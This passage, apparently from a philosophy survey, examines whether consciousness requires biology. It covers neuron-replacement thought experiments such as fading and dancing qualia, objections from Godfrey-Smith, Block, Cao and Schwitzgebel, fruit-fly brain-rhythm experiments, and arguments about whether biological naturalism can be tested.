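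Reproduction is another difficulty for the organizational account, because sperm do nothing to keep alive the animal that makes them, yet fertilizing eggs seems a clear example of a biological function. In a later article, the same three philosophers answered that parents and offspring can count as stages of one longer self-maintaining system. But this makes a trait's function depend on more than one lifetime, so the account seems to rely on history again. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that the organizational account is really a historical account.

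The organizational account also gives less help with meaning. On Millikan's theory, swallowing a pellet is a mistake because of the history of frogs' visual signals. An organizational theorist can say that such signals normally help keep this frog alive by getting it food. But a swampfrog whose first meal was a pellet would have no past successes against which swallowing it would count as a mistake.

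Finally, defining functions by their present effects, as organizational theorists do, avoids the Swampman problem but brings back the problem of the dormitive pill. If having a function means contributing to the body's survival, then having that function does not seem to be a further cause of survival, in addition to the muscle that pumps the blood. Selected-effect functionalists avoid this problem by defining functions in terms of their evolutionary past. But if experience requires such a past, then Swampman, whose brain is exactly like Davidson's, feels nothing when he burns his hand. The dormitive problem is easier to accept, because computational functionalists face it too, and because pains still make people pull their hands away, even if being pains is not what gives them this effect.

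## Would replacing neurons with chips change experience?

Suppose surgeons replace your neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, and each chip does what the neuron did. You go on talking and acting as you always have. If your experience doesn't change either, then experience depends on how a brain is organized and not on what it is made of. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls this perhaps the strongest argument for that conclusion, although he rejects it. Biological functionalists need to answer it too, because after the replacement none of the parts that do the thinking are alive.

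### From meaning to experience

In *The 'causal power' of machines*, the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1980) replied to Searle, who had argued that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. Pylyshyn imagined your brain cells being gradually replaced by chips with the same inputs and outputs. If Searle were right, he wrote, you would probably keep speaking just as you do now, but you would eventually stop meaning anything by it, which Pylyshyn found astonishing. He also challenged Searle to say whether the special material was the cell, the protein or the atom, since engineers could simulate any of them in something else.

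Searle's remark that a simulated storm gets nobody wet is weaker against replacement chips than against a program on a laptop. The chips send real signals to muscles and the remaining neurons, so they take over the neurons' work rather than just simulating it.

David Chalmers applied the case to experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defends a *principle of organizational invariance*, which holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kind of experience, as a matter of natural law. A functional organization, in his sense, consists of a set of parts, the possible states of each, and rules for how each part's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the parts. The description has to be detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-level description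 probably is.

### Joe at the basketball game

Chalmers argues by *reductio*: he assumes that his opponents are right and derives something very hard to believe. Suppose that a silicon system called Robot has your functional organization but no experience. You are at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. Robot is in the same situation and says the same things, but feels nothing. The *fading qualia* argument then runs as follows:

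1. A series of systems leads from you to Robot, and each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the system before it.
2. Each chip preserves every relevant function of the neuron it replaces, so all the systems have the same functional organization and the same dispositions to speak and act.
3. You are conscious and Robot is not, so somewhere along the series experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
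4. It does not vanish suddenly, because replacing one neuron would not wipe out a whole field of vivid experience.
5. If it fades, a system in the middle, Joe, has only dim experiences.
6. Joe has your functional organization, so he says and believes that his experiences are vivid.
7. A conscious, rational being whose thinking is unimpaired is not so badly wrong about its own experience.
8. So experience does not fade, and Robot is conscious after all.

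The first chip needs tiny transducers that convert electrical signals and ions into digital form and back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital link can replace the chemistry between them. By the end, no biochemical process is essential to the system. If other brain cells turn out to matter, chips replace those as well.

In Chalmers's thought experiment, Joe has had some of his neurons replaced with chips. He sees tepid pink where you see bright red and feels a mild twinge where you have a headache, yet he complains about the pain as loudly as you do. Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the system for this thought to occur. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before, when they supported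 thoughts about basketball, and Searle presumably doesn't mean that the chips are having the thought.

Chalmers allows that experience might fade through a range of borderline cases. He rejects this possibility because of what it implies about Joe, not because each step is small. He therefore avoids the mistake of arguing that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

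Chalmers accepts that the reasoning also applies to Block's nation. Surgeons could replace your neurons with tiny people instead of chips. The people could then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until a single person did all the work, as in the Chinese room. Chalmers thinks that if the causal organization survived, the experience would survive too, although it would not belong to the person doing the work. Anyone who thinks the nation feels nothing therefore has to find a fault in the argument.

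### A switch in the head

The fading qualia argument doesn't rule out an inverted spectrum. If you see red where your silicon counterpart sees blue, the systems in between might see various purples, and none of them need be wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences are. Chalmers deals with this possibility in a second reductio, the *dancing qualia* argument:

1. Suppose that you and a silicon system have the same functional organization, but you experience red where it experiences blue.
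2. Divide the series of systems between you into ten stages. Ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from red to blue, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences.
3. Let these two systems be you and Bill. They differ only in one circuit, which consists of neurons in you and chips in Bill.
4. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in your head as a backup, with a switch that puts one circuit or the other in control.
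5. The backup preserves every relevant function of your own circuit, so flipping the switch leaves your functional organization unchanged.
6. Flipping the switch makes you like Bill, so your experience changes noticeably, perhaps from red to blue.
7. Your functional organization is unchanged, so you notice nothing, however often the surgeons flip the switch.
8. A rational person who is paying attention would notice such a change.
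9. So the supposition is false, and systems with the same functional organization do not differ in this way.

The circuit makes up no more than a tenth of the system because replacing half might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the new one. Chalmers admits that the argument leaves room for very slight inversions, such as between dark red and a slightly darker red, because ten steps, each too small to notice, could lead from one to the other.

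He adds that molecules in your brain constantly change in ways that don't affect what your neurons do, so if experience depended on such details, your experiences might be changing now without your noticing. Someone who thinks biology matters can answer that replacing one molecule with another of the same kind is a much smaller change than replacing chemistry with electronics. But they then have to say which changes matter and why.

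Chalmers once thought dancing qualia made the better argument, but he now prefers fading qualia, according to Mogensen. An opponent of either argument can question whether the chips preserve every relevant function, or whether a person whose functions were unchanged would notice a change in experience.

### A millisecond here or there

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, denies that the chips could preserve every function. He doesn't think the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in other hardware makes sense, though philosophers talk as if there could be one. We can describe what a system does coarsely or finely. On a fine enough description, two physically different systems never do quite the same thing, so functional similarity is a matter of degree.

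Godfrey-Smith's simplest example of a functional difference between chips and neurons is timing. A chip might take a millisecond longer than the neuron it replaced, or two chips might be slightly less well synchronized. A chip might also release a few more ions, or your arm might rise a millimetre higher. Most of these differences will not matter much, but they still change what the system does. Chalmers wrote in *Reality+* (2022) that a simulation would include any physical process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith thinks an extra millisecond does make such a difference, and that it also changes experience very slightly if the experience depends on the process that lasts longer.

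As the surgeons replace more neurons, small differences accumulate in the patient's inner processes, in the timing of her actions and in how exactly she repeats them. Godfrey-Smith concludes that we have no reason to think her experience stays the same. It might change a little at first and then a lot. In the dancing qualia case, an observer with good enough instruments could detect the switch, whether or not the patient notices anything.

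Godfrey-Smith's answer is a functionalist one. He claims that physical make-up affects what a system does. In a later article, *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he says that biological naturalism is not the idea that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and yet differ in whether they are conscious. He can accept Chalmers's principle, because the principle is only that *if* two systems have the same organization, they have the same experience. Chalmers noted that if silicon could not do a neuron's job, his principle would imply nothing about silicon.

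Chalmers could reply that a chip can exactly duplicate a neuron at a chosen level of description. For example, a chip could match a neuron perfectly if we record only whether the neuron fires in each hundredth of a second. But anyone who relies on this level has to show that no finer detail matters to experience. Chalmers chose his level because it determines how a person is disposed to behave, and behaviour can also be described in more or less detail.

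### The brain's own noise

Chalmers had another answer in *The Conscious Mind*, which he raised again when Godfrey-Smith presented his argument. Brains are noisy, so a neuron that receives the same input twice may respond slightly differently each time. Its responses fall within a band, and a chip whose response falls within that band does only what the neuron itself might have done. An approximate copy of the neuron is therefore as good as an exact one.

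Whether this works depends on how the chip's errors are distributed. Suppose that a neuron responds after 10 milliseconds on average, and that its response time typically varies by about 1 millisecond. A chip that averages 10.1 milliseconds is well inside the band. Now let a signal pass through *n* of these units in a row. If the random variations are independent, they partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of *n*, while the chips' constant extra delay grows with *n* itself:

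extra delay = 0.1 × n ms

typical random variation = 1 × √n ms

After 100 units, the extra delay and the random variation are both 10 milliseconds. After 10,000, the extra delay is one second, while the random variation is only about a tenth of a second. So a long chain of chips can leave the band even though each chip stays inside it. An engineer could prevent this by giving each chip the neuron's average delay and the same pattern of random variation. The copy would then differ from your brain only as much as your brain's own activity might have varied by chance. The answer from noise works for such a copy, but not for one whose parts merely stay inside the band.

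Godfrey-Smith objects that a comparison of single operations leaves out what happens over time. A neuron's own activity and the other living processes around it keep changing the rules it follows, so small differences between a brain and its copy will compound. He also regards the role of noise as another functional difference between living and artificial systems, not as a reason to accept a less exact match.

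A chip could also change with use, and engineers could try to make it change as a neuron does. How closely they could match a neuron without rebuilding most of the cell is an empirical question. Rosa Cao argues that what neurons do severely limits which materials could do it, and Godfrey-Smith credits her with persuading him. But the compounding of small differences alone doesn't show that experience would fade. Your brain would also have developed differently if you had taken another route to work this morning, and you would still be conscious.

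Godfrey-Smith's objection also doesn't defeat a modified version of the Joe case. Suppose the chips are imperfect, so that Joe speaks a few milliseconds late and his gestures are slightly off. If his headache has faded to a twinge but he still sincerely complains that it is throbbing, he is about as wrong as in the original story. To avoid this result, Godfrey-Smith has to say either that Joe's experience has changed no more than his judgements have, or that enough replacement would change both substantially. The second option is consistent with his view, but it implies that patients would start to behave differently, or at least say that something felt wrong, whereas Chalmers expects them to report that nothing has changed.

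### If the copy were exact

Michael Tye, who thinks that a person with silicon neurons would be conscious, saw no reason why chips could not duplicate the neurons' inputs and outputs. Block raised engineering doubts about this in "Fading Qualia: A Response to Michael Tye" (2019). Some neurotransmitters spread slowly through the fluid around cells, and many types of molecule pass directly between neurons through channels called gap junctions. A chip might not be able to simulate all this quickly enough in so small a space. But Block granted for the sake of argument that the duplication was possible.

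Block mainly objected that Tye's argument begs the question. The two sides disagree about whether experience could change while function stayed the same, so Tye cannot settle the matter by observing that the patient's function stays the same. Block also complained that Tye appealed to "plausibility" at every crucial point, and counted ten uses of the word and its variants. As evidence that people can be drastically wrong about their own condition, he mentioned patients who are paralysed on one side of the body and sincerely deny it.

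Chalmers had already discussed a similar condition, in which blind people insist that they can see. He replied that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as yours. Mogensen reports Block's 2023 reply that something has gone wrong with Joe, because the processes by which he judges his experiences no longer track them. If Chalmers says that Joe must be healthy because he has your functional organization, he assumes that functional organization settles whether a mind is healthy, which Block denies.

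Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the new circuit sends the rest of the brain exactly the same signals as the old one, introspection has nothing to detect, so it isn't absurd to suppose that the patient would miss a real change in her experience after the switch. This greatly weakens the dancing qualia argument, because if the patient by stipulation notices nothing whether or not her experience changes, her failure to notice is no evidence that it hasn't.

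Mogensen avoids saying that Joe is mistaken. He suggests that your experience of the game might be a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, in the way that water is H₂O, so that the same pattern in other materials would not be the same experience. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. There is no exact point at which it stops being one, just as there is no exact point at which a man becomes bald. It is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has your vivid experience, and since he has no other experience, not even a dim one, it is indeterminate whether he has any experience at all.

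This avoids both sudden disappearance and fading, but it implies that there is sometimes no fact about whether someone who complains of a headache feels anything. That is much harder to accept than there being no fact about whether a man is bald. Mogensen must also assume that experience is a pattern in the brain as a whole. If colour experience depended only on a small visual area, replacing that area might remove Joe's experience of colour and leave the rest intact, and he would again be wrong about what he saw.

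Biological functionalists can't adopt Block's reply, because he allows experience to differ between systems that do exactly the same things, which suits the realizer view but contradicts functionalism. Biological functionalists can say only that the chips preserve some functions and not others. An organismic functionalist who requires every cell to maintain itself can point out that chips don't repair their own membranes. But if the chips still produce the same judgements, this functionalist has to explain how Joe could be so wrong about his own experience, and will have to rely on the doubts about introspection that Block and Schwitzgebel raise. An organismic functionalist who requires only that the brain regulate a living body avoids this difficulty, since the chips would still regulate the body.

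Dretske's theory that experience depends on evolutionary history is also vulnerable to replacement arguments. Chalmers admits that the switch can't test such a theory, because flipping it doesn't change the patient's past, but he thinks the fading qualia argument can. If a new chip has no selected-effect function, Dretske must say that experience disappears as chips replace neurons. He could reply that the chip inherits the neuron's function because engineers copied what the neuron did, but then a whole artificial brain could inherit its functions in the same way.

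### Rhythms across the brain

Godfrey-Smith's argument shows that chips would differ from neurons, but not that the differences would affect experience. He acknowledges this, and makes a separate proposal about which features of nervous systems do affect it.

Neurons signal to particular other neurons across synapses, forming a network. Nervous systems also have *large-scale dynamic properties*, such as the rhythmic waves that an electroencephalogram (EEG) detects through the scalp. These waves depend largely on ions crossing cell membranes in amounts too small to make a neuron fire. In humans, synchronized rhythms seem to help integrate what we see, and they change with attention, sleep and anaesthesia. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that the combination of network signalling and large-scale rhythm is central to the biology of experience. He calls this the *neural dynamics of subjectivity*.

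Godfrey-Smith tries to connect the brain's rhythms with what experience is like. At any moment, you attend to one thing while others stay in the background, and your mood, energy and sense of your body colour the whole experience. If the brain's state is a diffuse pattern that sight, touch and mood can all disturb, it makes sense that each of them affects how everything feels. Block suggests instead that the constant switching between electrical and chemical signalling is what matters. Godfrey-Smith grants that chemical synapses may be the best way to build a brain that can rewire itself, but he doesn't see why switching between the two kinds of signalling would help explain experience.

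Godfrey-Smith's own proposal explains the structure of experience better than it explains why there is any experience. A computer program could also have a global state that many inputs affect, and a critic could ask why an electrical field should feel like anything when a set of stored numbers does not. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) makes a related point about Block's work, that if a biological mechanism affects behaviour through known processes, it is unclear why that mechanism is crucial when another could make the same contribution. Godfrey-Smith can answer that a field acts on many cells at once, so replacing it with a list of signals between pairs of cells changes what the brain does. That would be a functional difference, and some of his evidence that it matters comes from flies.

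### What catches a fly's attention

In "Salience Modulates 20–30 Hz Brain Activity in *Drosophila*" (2003), Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan reported the earlier of the two experiments Godfrey-Smith describes. They moved a shape across a fruit fly's field of view while recording electrical activity in its brain. The shape produced a response in the *beta* range, between 20 and 30 cycles per second, and a slower wave that behaved differently.

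| What the experimenters varied | Beta response (20–30 Hz) | Slower wave |
|---|---|---|
| Association with reward | Changed | Did not change |
| Shape of the object | Changed | Did not change |
| Lighting of figure and background | Did not change | Changed |
| Sleep-like state | Much weaker | Not much weaker |

The slower wave seems to follow the light reaching the eye. The beta response seems to follow what interests the fly, since it changes when the fly has a reason to care about an object and weakens in a sleep-like state.

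In 2020 Martyna Grabowska, van Swinderen and their colleagues tested the connection with attention more directly. They showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, both slower than the beta rhythm. A fly's brain activity follows the flicker of the object it is attending to, so the researchers could tell which object that was. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and in the control condition their brain activity matched the flicker of the larger one more closely.

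The experimenters then trained the flies to associate the smaller object with reward by activating a reward circuit with *optogenetics*, a technique for switching on chosen neurons with light. When the flies saw both objects again, they were more likely to attend to the smaller one. The beta rhythm also became *phase locked* to the smaller object's flicker, meaning the two kept a steady relation in time. So the rhythm's timing shifts with the fly's interest rather than simply following the largest object.

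These experiments give good evidence that a brain with no cortex has, and may use, a rhythm that accompanies selective attention. They don't show that the rhythm causes the attention. Activating the reward circuit changed both, so the rhythm might be a by-product of whatever directs the fly towards an object. Testing this would require disrupting the rhythm without changing the neurons' other signals.

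Inferring experience from attention requires a further premise, which the fly data cannot establish. Humans usually experience what they attend to, but not always. In 1999 Robert Kentridge and colleagues reported that a man with blindsight, who had lost conscious vision in part of his visual field, responded faster to targets there when a cue had drawn his attention to their location. A fly might likewise select objects without experiencing them. Its weaker beta response in a sleep-like state is suggestive, because human experience also fades in deep sleep, but so do attention and responsiveness.

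Godfrey-Smith also draws on evidence from animals other than flies. New Savanna's *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which he argues that insects, vertebrates and octopuses evolved complex behaviour separately, with very different brain layouts, but kept similar large-scale dynamics. These dynamics are therefore a better candidate than the cortex for something all conscious animals share, and they would allow the fine-grained view to include the octopus. But animals might share them only because connected neurons tend to produce them. Even *Hydra*, a tiny relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, has such dynamics. Godfrey-Smith therefore holds that consciousness also requires a point of view, which depends on sensing and acting, and he expects consciousness to come in degrees.

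If he is right, a conscious machine would need patterns of activity physically like those in brains, not just a model of them. He thinks engineers may be able to build hardware that produces such patterns, but that current computers don't produce them whatever program they run. The surgeons' chips would fail for the same reason if they sent all the right signals between cells but produced no large-scale field. If they also produced the field, he would have much less reason to expect the patient's experience to fade.

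Block pointed out to Godfrey-Smith that electric lights expose our brains to flicker at many frequencies, and that flicker can affect the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms mattered so much to experience, he asked, shouldn't modern lighting have obvious effects on it? Godfrey-Smith conceded that this was a good question. The fly experiments make it more pressing, since they work only because a flickering object produces brain activity at the rate it flickers.

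Part of the answer may be that most lamps flicker at 100 or 120 cycles per second, far above the beta range. A slower flicker, such as a strobe light at around ten flashes a second, makes many people see moving patterns and colours that aren't there, even with their eyes closed. Godfrey-Smith's proposal would lead us to expect this, but a strobe also changes when individual neurons fire. A computational functionalist can therefore attribute the hallucinations to the changed firing and give the large-scale rhythm no role of its own.

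## Is biological functionalism a distinct position, and can it be tested?

If the brain's rhythms do turn out to matter to experience, a computational functionalist can add them to the program. A detailed enough simulation would have a variable for every wave. Critics can say the same about any function a biologist proposes, and they suspect that biological functionalism will always turn into one of its rivals. Their argument is a dilemma:

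1. Either we can describe the biological functions that make a mind without saying what physical quantities they involve, or we can't.
2. If we can, a computer could perform them, and biological functionalism is computational functionalism with a longer list of functions.
3. If we can't, the material is doing the work, and biological functionalism is an identity theory.

### A longer list

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of consciousness, gives the reasoning behind line 2. A computation is a causal organization that physically different systems can share, so if a brain is conscious because of such an organization, anything else that has it is a candidate for consciousness. The same reasoning applies whether the organization regulates a heartbeat or plans a route.

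The list of functions can become very long. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) sets conditions for an artificial system to realize the organization of a conscious biological one. The artificial system must match the biological system's states one to one, match its dispositions to move between them, and have a counterpart for every boundary variable that helps define the biological organization. Since the biological system can include a body and its surroundings, the list could include blood sugar and body temperature.

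But the counterpart of blood sugar might be only a voltage. An organismic functionalist requires the system to have real needs and meet them, which a one-to-one match between states doesn't guarantee. Biological functionalists can therefore avoid line 2 by saying which physical results they require.

They don't thereby accept line 3, which confuses physical quantities with materials. Pumping blood, like lifting a valve, requires a particular physical result but not a particular material. It doesn't require a particular mechanism either. Some patients with failing hearts have an implanted pump whose rotor spins continuously, so their blood flows steadily and a doctor may find no pulse. Schwitzgebel and Pober, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, treat flexibility as a matter of degree. A property might allow only one kind of realizer, any kind at all, or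 something in between, and line 3 omits the cases in between.

The middle position is easier to defend for some functions than for others. According to Schwitzgebel, functionalists can insist on concrete inputs and outputs but have to describe the relations among mental states abstractly. This suits the organismic version, because when a brain regulates blood sugar it acts on the rest of the body, which counts as a concrete output.

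Fine-grained functionalists are in a harder position, because the waves of ions they care about are inside the brain. If the waves matter because they coordinate distant groups of cells, a critic will ask why something else couldn't coordinate them. The functionalist can answer that coordination has physical requirements. For instance, whatever coordinates the cells might have to reach every cell in a region within a few milliseconds and grow stronger as more cells become active. Each requirement rules out some materials without requiring a particular one, and how many would be left is an empirical question.

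### One molecule with several jobs

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that very few different physical make-ups could support the same psychological properties. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical make-ups share some of these properties, but Cao argues that this is less likely than it seemed. Philosophers usually illustrated multiple realizability with things that have one clear purpose, and thought of neurons as cells that either fire or don't. Neuroscientists have since found many activities besides firing that matter to how brains work.

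One of her examples is nitric oxide. An ordinary neurotransmitter crosses a narrow gap to a particular cell, but nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes and can affect any cell nearby. Blood vessels in the brain also release it, and so send signals to nerve fibres. A substitute would have to spread at the right speed, act on the right proteins and disappear soon enough.

Adenosine shows how closely signalling depends on metabolism. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, and adenosine is left over when ATP breaks down. It builds up when the brain works hard and acts on receptors that mostly quieten neurons. This is one reason people get sleepy, and caffeine keeps them awake by blocking those receptors. A waste product of the brain's fuel therefore also signals how much fuel the brain has used. Cao notes that neurons already respond to guanosine, a close chemical relative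 that an engineer might try as a replacement, and its effects only partly overlap with those of adenosine.

Astrocytes, the star-shaped cells that help to nourish neurons, also regulate synapses. In fruit flies they directly control startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals. Dopamine is involved in learning from rewards, the control of thought and blood flow in the brain. Cao attributes this entanglement of metabolism and signalling to how the brain evolved.

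A digital computer could in principle calculate everything these molecules do, but a brain also has to act in time. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. A machine that needed a year to calculate the next second of brain activity would be too slow to catch a ball. Some simulations may be physically impossible in the time and space available, even though they are computable in theory.

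### Compensating for a difference

The philosophers Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett reply that different parts can do the same job if one difference makes up for another. The electrical resistance of a wire illustrates the idea:

R = ρL / A

Here L is the wire's length, A is its cross-sectional area, and ρ measures how poorly its material conducts. Aluminium conducts less well than copper, so an aluminium wire needs a cross-sectional area about 60 per cent larger to have the same resistance as a copper wire of the same length. Either metal can be used if only resistance matters.

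Compensating for a change of material becomes harder when a part has more jobs to do. An aluminium wire that carries current as well as a copper one is thicker and weighs about half as much. If the wire must also fit a narrow hole and balance a particular weight, aluminium can't replace copper. Cao's examples suggest that molecules in the brain are more like this wire than like one that only has to carry current. They don't prove that compensation always fails, since engineers might divide the jobs among several new parts.

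Mazviita Chirimuuta gave a different reply in a 2018 review that Cao quotes approvingly. Chirimuuta argued that living cells may be crucial to what nervous systems do, even though those functions are multiply realized. Cells constantly replace their molecules and adjust to disturbances, but larger patterns survive, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. The functions that matter may therefore be visible only at a middle level of description. This is good evidence that many slightly different arrangements of living tissue can support the same function, but weaker evidence that silicon could, because living cells make the repairs that keep the pattern stable.

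Cao doubts that anything very unlike a brain could do everything a brain does in ordinary life, but she is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities, such as a particular visual task, for which fewer details matter. She takes no position on whether experience always goes with functional organization. If it does, her argument implies that few materials can support experience like ours.

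Other philosophers, including Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, have used similar considerations to defend updated identity theories. Cao denies that her view is an identity theory. She considers a brain that is green instead of greyish pink. Probably no combination of green materials could do what a brain does, so a green duplicate may be impossible, but no one would conclude that having a mind consists partly in not being green. In the same way, a mind might need neurons only because nothing else can do what neurons do. A functionalist and an identity theorist could then agree about which actual systems have minds and still disagree about why.

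### When the mechanism itself matters

*Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (Block 2026) defends a view that differs from Cao's but is easily confused with it. In a January 2026 interview on Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, Block pointed out that gears, relays and transistors can all multiply. Computational functionalists think that consciousness can likewise be realized by different mechanisms, whereas Block thinks it may require a particular kind of realizer.

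Block calls the processes that underlie computations *subcomputational*. Such a process may itself compute something, but according to SelfAwarePatterns, Block argues that if we keep looking at lower levels, we will reach processes that don't, unless the universe is ultimately made of information.

The name "meat" is slightly misleading, since the view Block described to Carroll is about mechanisms rather than materials. Neurons work by moving ions such as potassium and calcium, but Block allows that neurons with different ions, or perhaps even some silicon device, might have similar mechanisms. He contrasted this with Seth's view, which he takes to be that the material itself matters, though Loginov and colleagues describe Seth as allowing more than one substrate.

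Block's main candidate is electrochemical signalling. In our brains, signals are mostly electrical within neurons and chemical between them. Comb jellies may have been the first animals to branch off from the rest. In at least one stage of life, they seem to have a purely electrical nerve net, with chemical synapses only where it connects to other cells. Block regards them as an evolutionary dead end, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems gave rise to insects, octopuses and mammals. Chandaria and colleagues explain that electrochemical signalling also supports the large-scale rhythms that Godfrey-Smith considers important, and that these rhythms have no counterpart in a purely electrical or digital system.

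The comparison with comb jellies is weak evidence because they are only one lineage and differ from other animals in many ways. Chemical synapses might also have helped other animals become complex just by making learning more flexible, in which case the synapses would explain intelligence but not experience. Block calls his proposal "really just a speculation" and says that biologists still disagree about which animals came first.

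Cao and Block could agree that no existing computer is conscious. They disagree about a hypothetical system, made of some unfamiliar material, that does everything a brain does in every relevant detail. Cao doubts that such a system is possible, because she thinks the brain's chemistry does things that few other materials could do. But as a functionalist, she would have to say that such a system had a mind like ours. Block could say that it might have no experience, because it might do the same things by the wrong mechanism.

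SelfAwarePatterns objects that every realizer also plays a lower-level role, so the question is which level matters. Block is vulnerable to this objection because he is willing to change the ions, which means he must be describing the mechanism by what its parts do, much as a fine-grained functionalist would. His view still differs from functionalism in allowing details to matter to experience even if they don't affect what mental states do, for example by changing how quickly one state causes another.

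Block admits that he has no direct evidence that his mechanisms matter. He argues that we can judge other beings only by extrapolating from ourselves, and that we don't know whether to extrapolate from our computations or from the mechanisms beneath them. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) also cites his argument that introspection alone can't settle the matter. The choice matters in practice because extrapolating from computations favours sophisticated AI systems, while extrapolating from mechanisms favours insects. Block told Carroll that if he had to assign probabilities, he would give each side 50 per cent.

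A third position, the biological computationalism of Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, avoids the contrast between computation and biology. It holds that continuous and tightly coupled processes in living tissue are themselves computations. In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, a talk about their work, the speaker says he is less interested in today's AI than in what a neuron or a population of neurons can compute.

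Milinkovic and Aru can accept line 2 of the dilemma without accepting that an ordinary computer could have a mind. But their use of "computation" doesn't resolve the original disagreement. If a biological computation is medium-independent, a different device could carry it out. If it depends on real ions and electrical fields, it isn't a computation in Piccinini's sense, and their position is closer to Godfrey-Smith's than their terminology suggests.

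### Frogs and aliens

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, divides biological naturalism into two "flavours". On Flavour One, familiar kinds of computer can't achieve some broad ability that consciousness requires. A broad ability is one that is easy to observe from outside, or that belongs to a coarse cognitive mechanism such as long-term memory. On Flavour Two, a computer could have all the broad abilities of a conscious animal and still not be conscious, because it would lack certain low-level processes. Schwitzgebel suggests reading Godfrey-Smith as a defender of Flavour One, Searle as a defender of Flavour Two, and Block as exploring both.

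A defender of Flavour One has to show that some ability is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers couldn't have it. Most of the abilities that scientists propose, such as monitoring one's own states or integrating a lot of information, seem possible for a computer. If frogs are conscious, the defender must also hold that no ordinary computer could ever do what a frog does. Computers are not especially good at controlling a body in a complicated environment, but Schwitzgebel thinks they are getting better at it.

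Flavour Two has different problems. Intelligent aliens have probably evolved from many different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only those chemically similar to us were conscious. Flavour Two also implies that consciousness makes surprisingly little difference to what a being can do. Two beings could both learn, talk, cooperate and make long-term plans, yet only one would be conscious. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but he thinks that anyone who believes it needs to argue for it.

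Organismic functionalism fits best under Flavour One, because an observer can see whether something keeps itself going. No program makes a laptop find its own energy and repair its own parts, so organismic functionalists can name an ability that ordinary computers lack. Showing that consciousness requires this ability is harder. Fine-grained functionalists could defend Flavour One if fine biological detail affects what an animal can do. If it makes no noticeable difference, they could only defend the other flavour, and would have to explain why such detail should matter to experience.

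### The patient who reports no change

In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask which forms of biological naturalism scientists could test. Whether a biological difference would show in behaviour is also central to their paper. On what they call *Type A* views, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, but only the living system would be conscious. On *Type B* views, living systems can process information in ways that nothing else can, and consciousness depends on this.

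They argue that no experiment could support a Type A view:

1. Scientific evidence about consciousness ultimately depends on what people report and do.
2. Suppose surgeons replace a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip. On a Type A view, the chip could process information exactly as the original tissue did.
3. The patient would then give the same reports and behave in the same way in every experiment.
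4. So no experiment could show that her experience had changed or disappeared.

The argument resembles the *unfolding argument*, which Doerig and three colleagues published in 2019. Their target was integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts causally affect one another. Consider a circuit, f, that receives an input x at each of three moments and feeds its own state, h, back into itself:

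h₁ = f(x₁, h₀)

h₂ = f(x₂, h₁)

h₃ = f(x₃, h₂)

An engineer can "unfold" this circuit by building three copies of f in a row, each passing its result to the next. The row produces the same h₃ from the same inputs without feedback. Given enough copies, this method also works for any fixed length of time and for much larger networks. Integrated information theorists say that a system without feedback has no consciousness, even if it produces the same reports as a conscious system. Doerig and colleagues concluded that the theory is either false or untestable. The theory is false if we believe the unfolded system's reports, but if we don't, we have no clear reason to rely on reports when we test the theory in other systems.

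Klatzmann and Doerig think that Type A views face a similar problem, and they suggest that real cases are getting closer. In 2021 researchers reported implanting electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then saw simple shapes and patterns of light. Klatzmann and Doerig say that a Type A theorist would always have to doubt the patient's reports, because the implant isn't biological. This seems wrong, because the electrodes stimulate living neurons. The theorist can say that those neurons produce the experience, just as they do when signals come from the eye. The problem would arise only if an implant replaced the cortex.

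### What Block can say

Klatzmann and Doerig admit that a Type A view might be true, but they object that it makes no difference to science. A believer in the realizer view has several replies.

The chip case counts equally against the opposite view, because the patient would say the same things whichever side was right, as with the switch in the dancing qualia argument. Klatzmann and Doerig can recommend trusting her reports, which is good advice for most medical purposes. But the recommendation is a rule for interpreting the evidence, so her reports can't show that it is correct.

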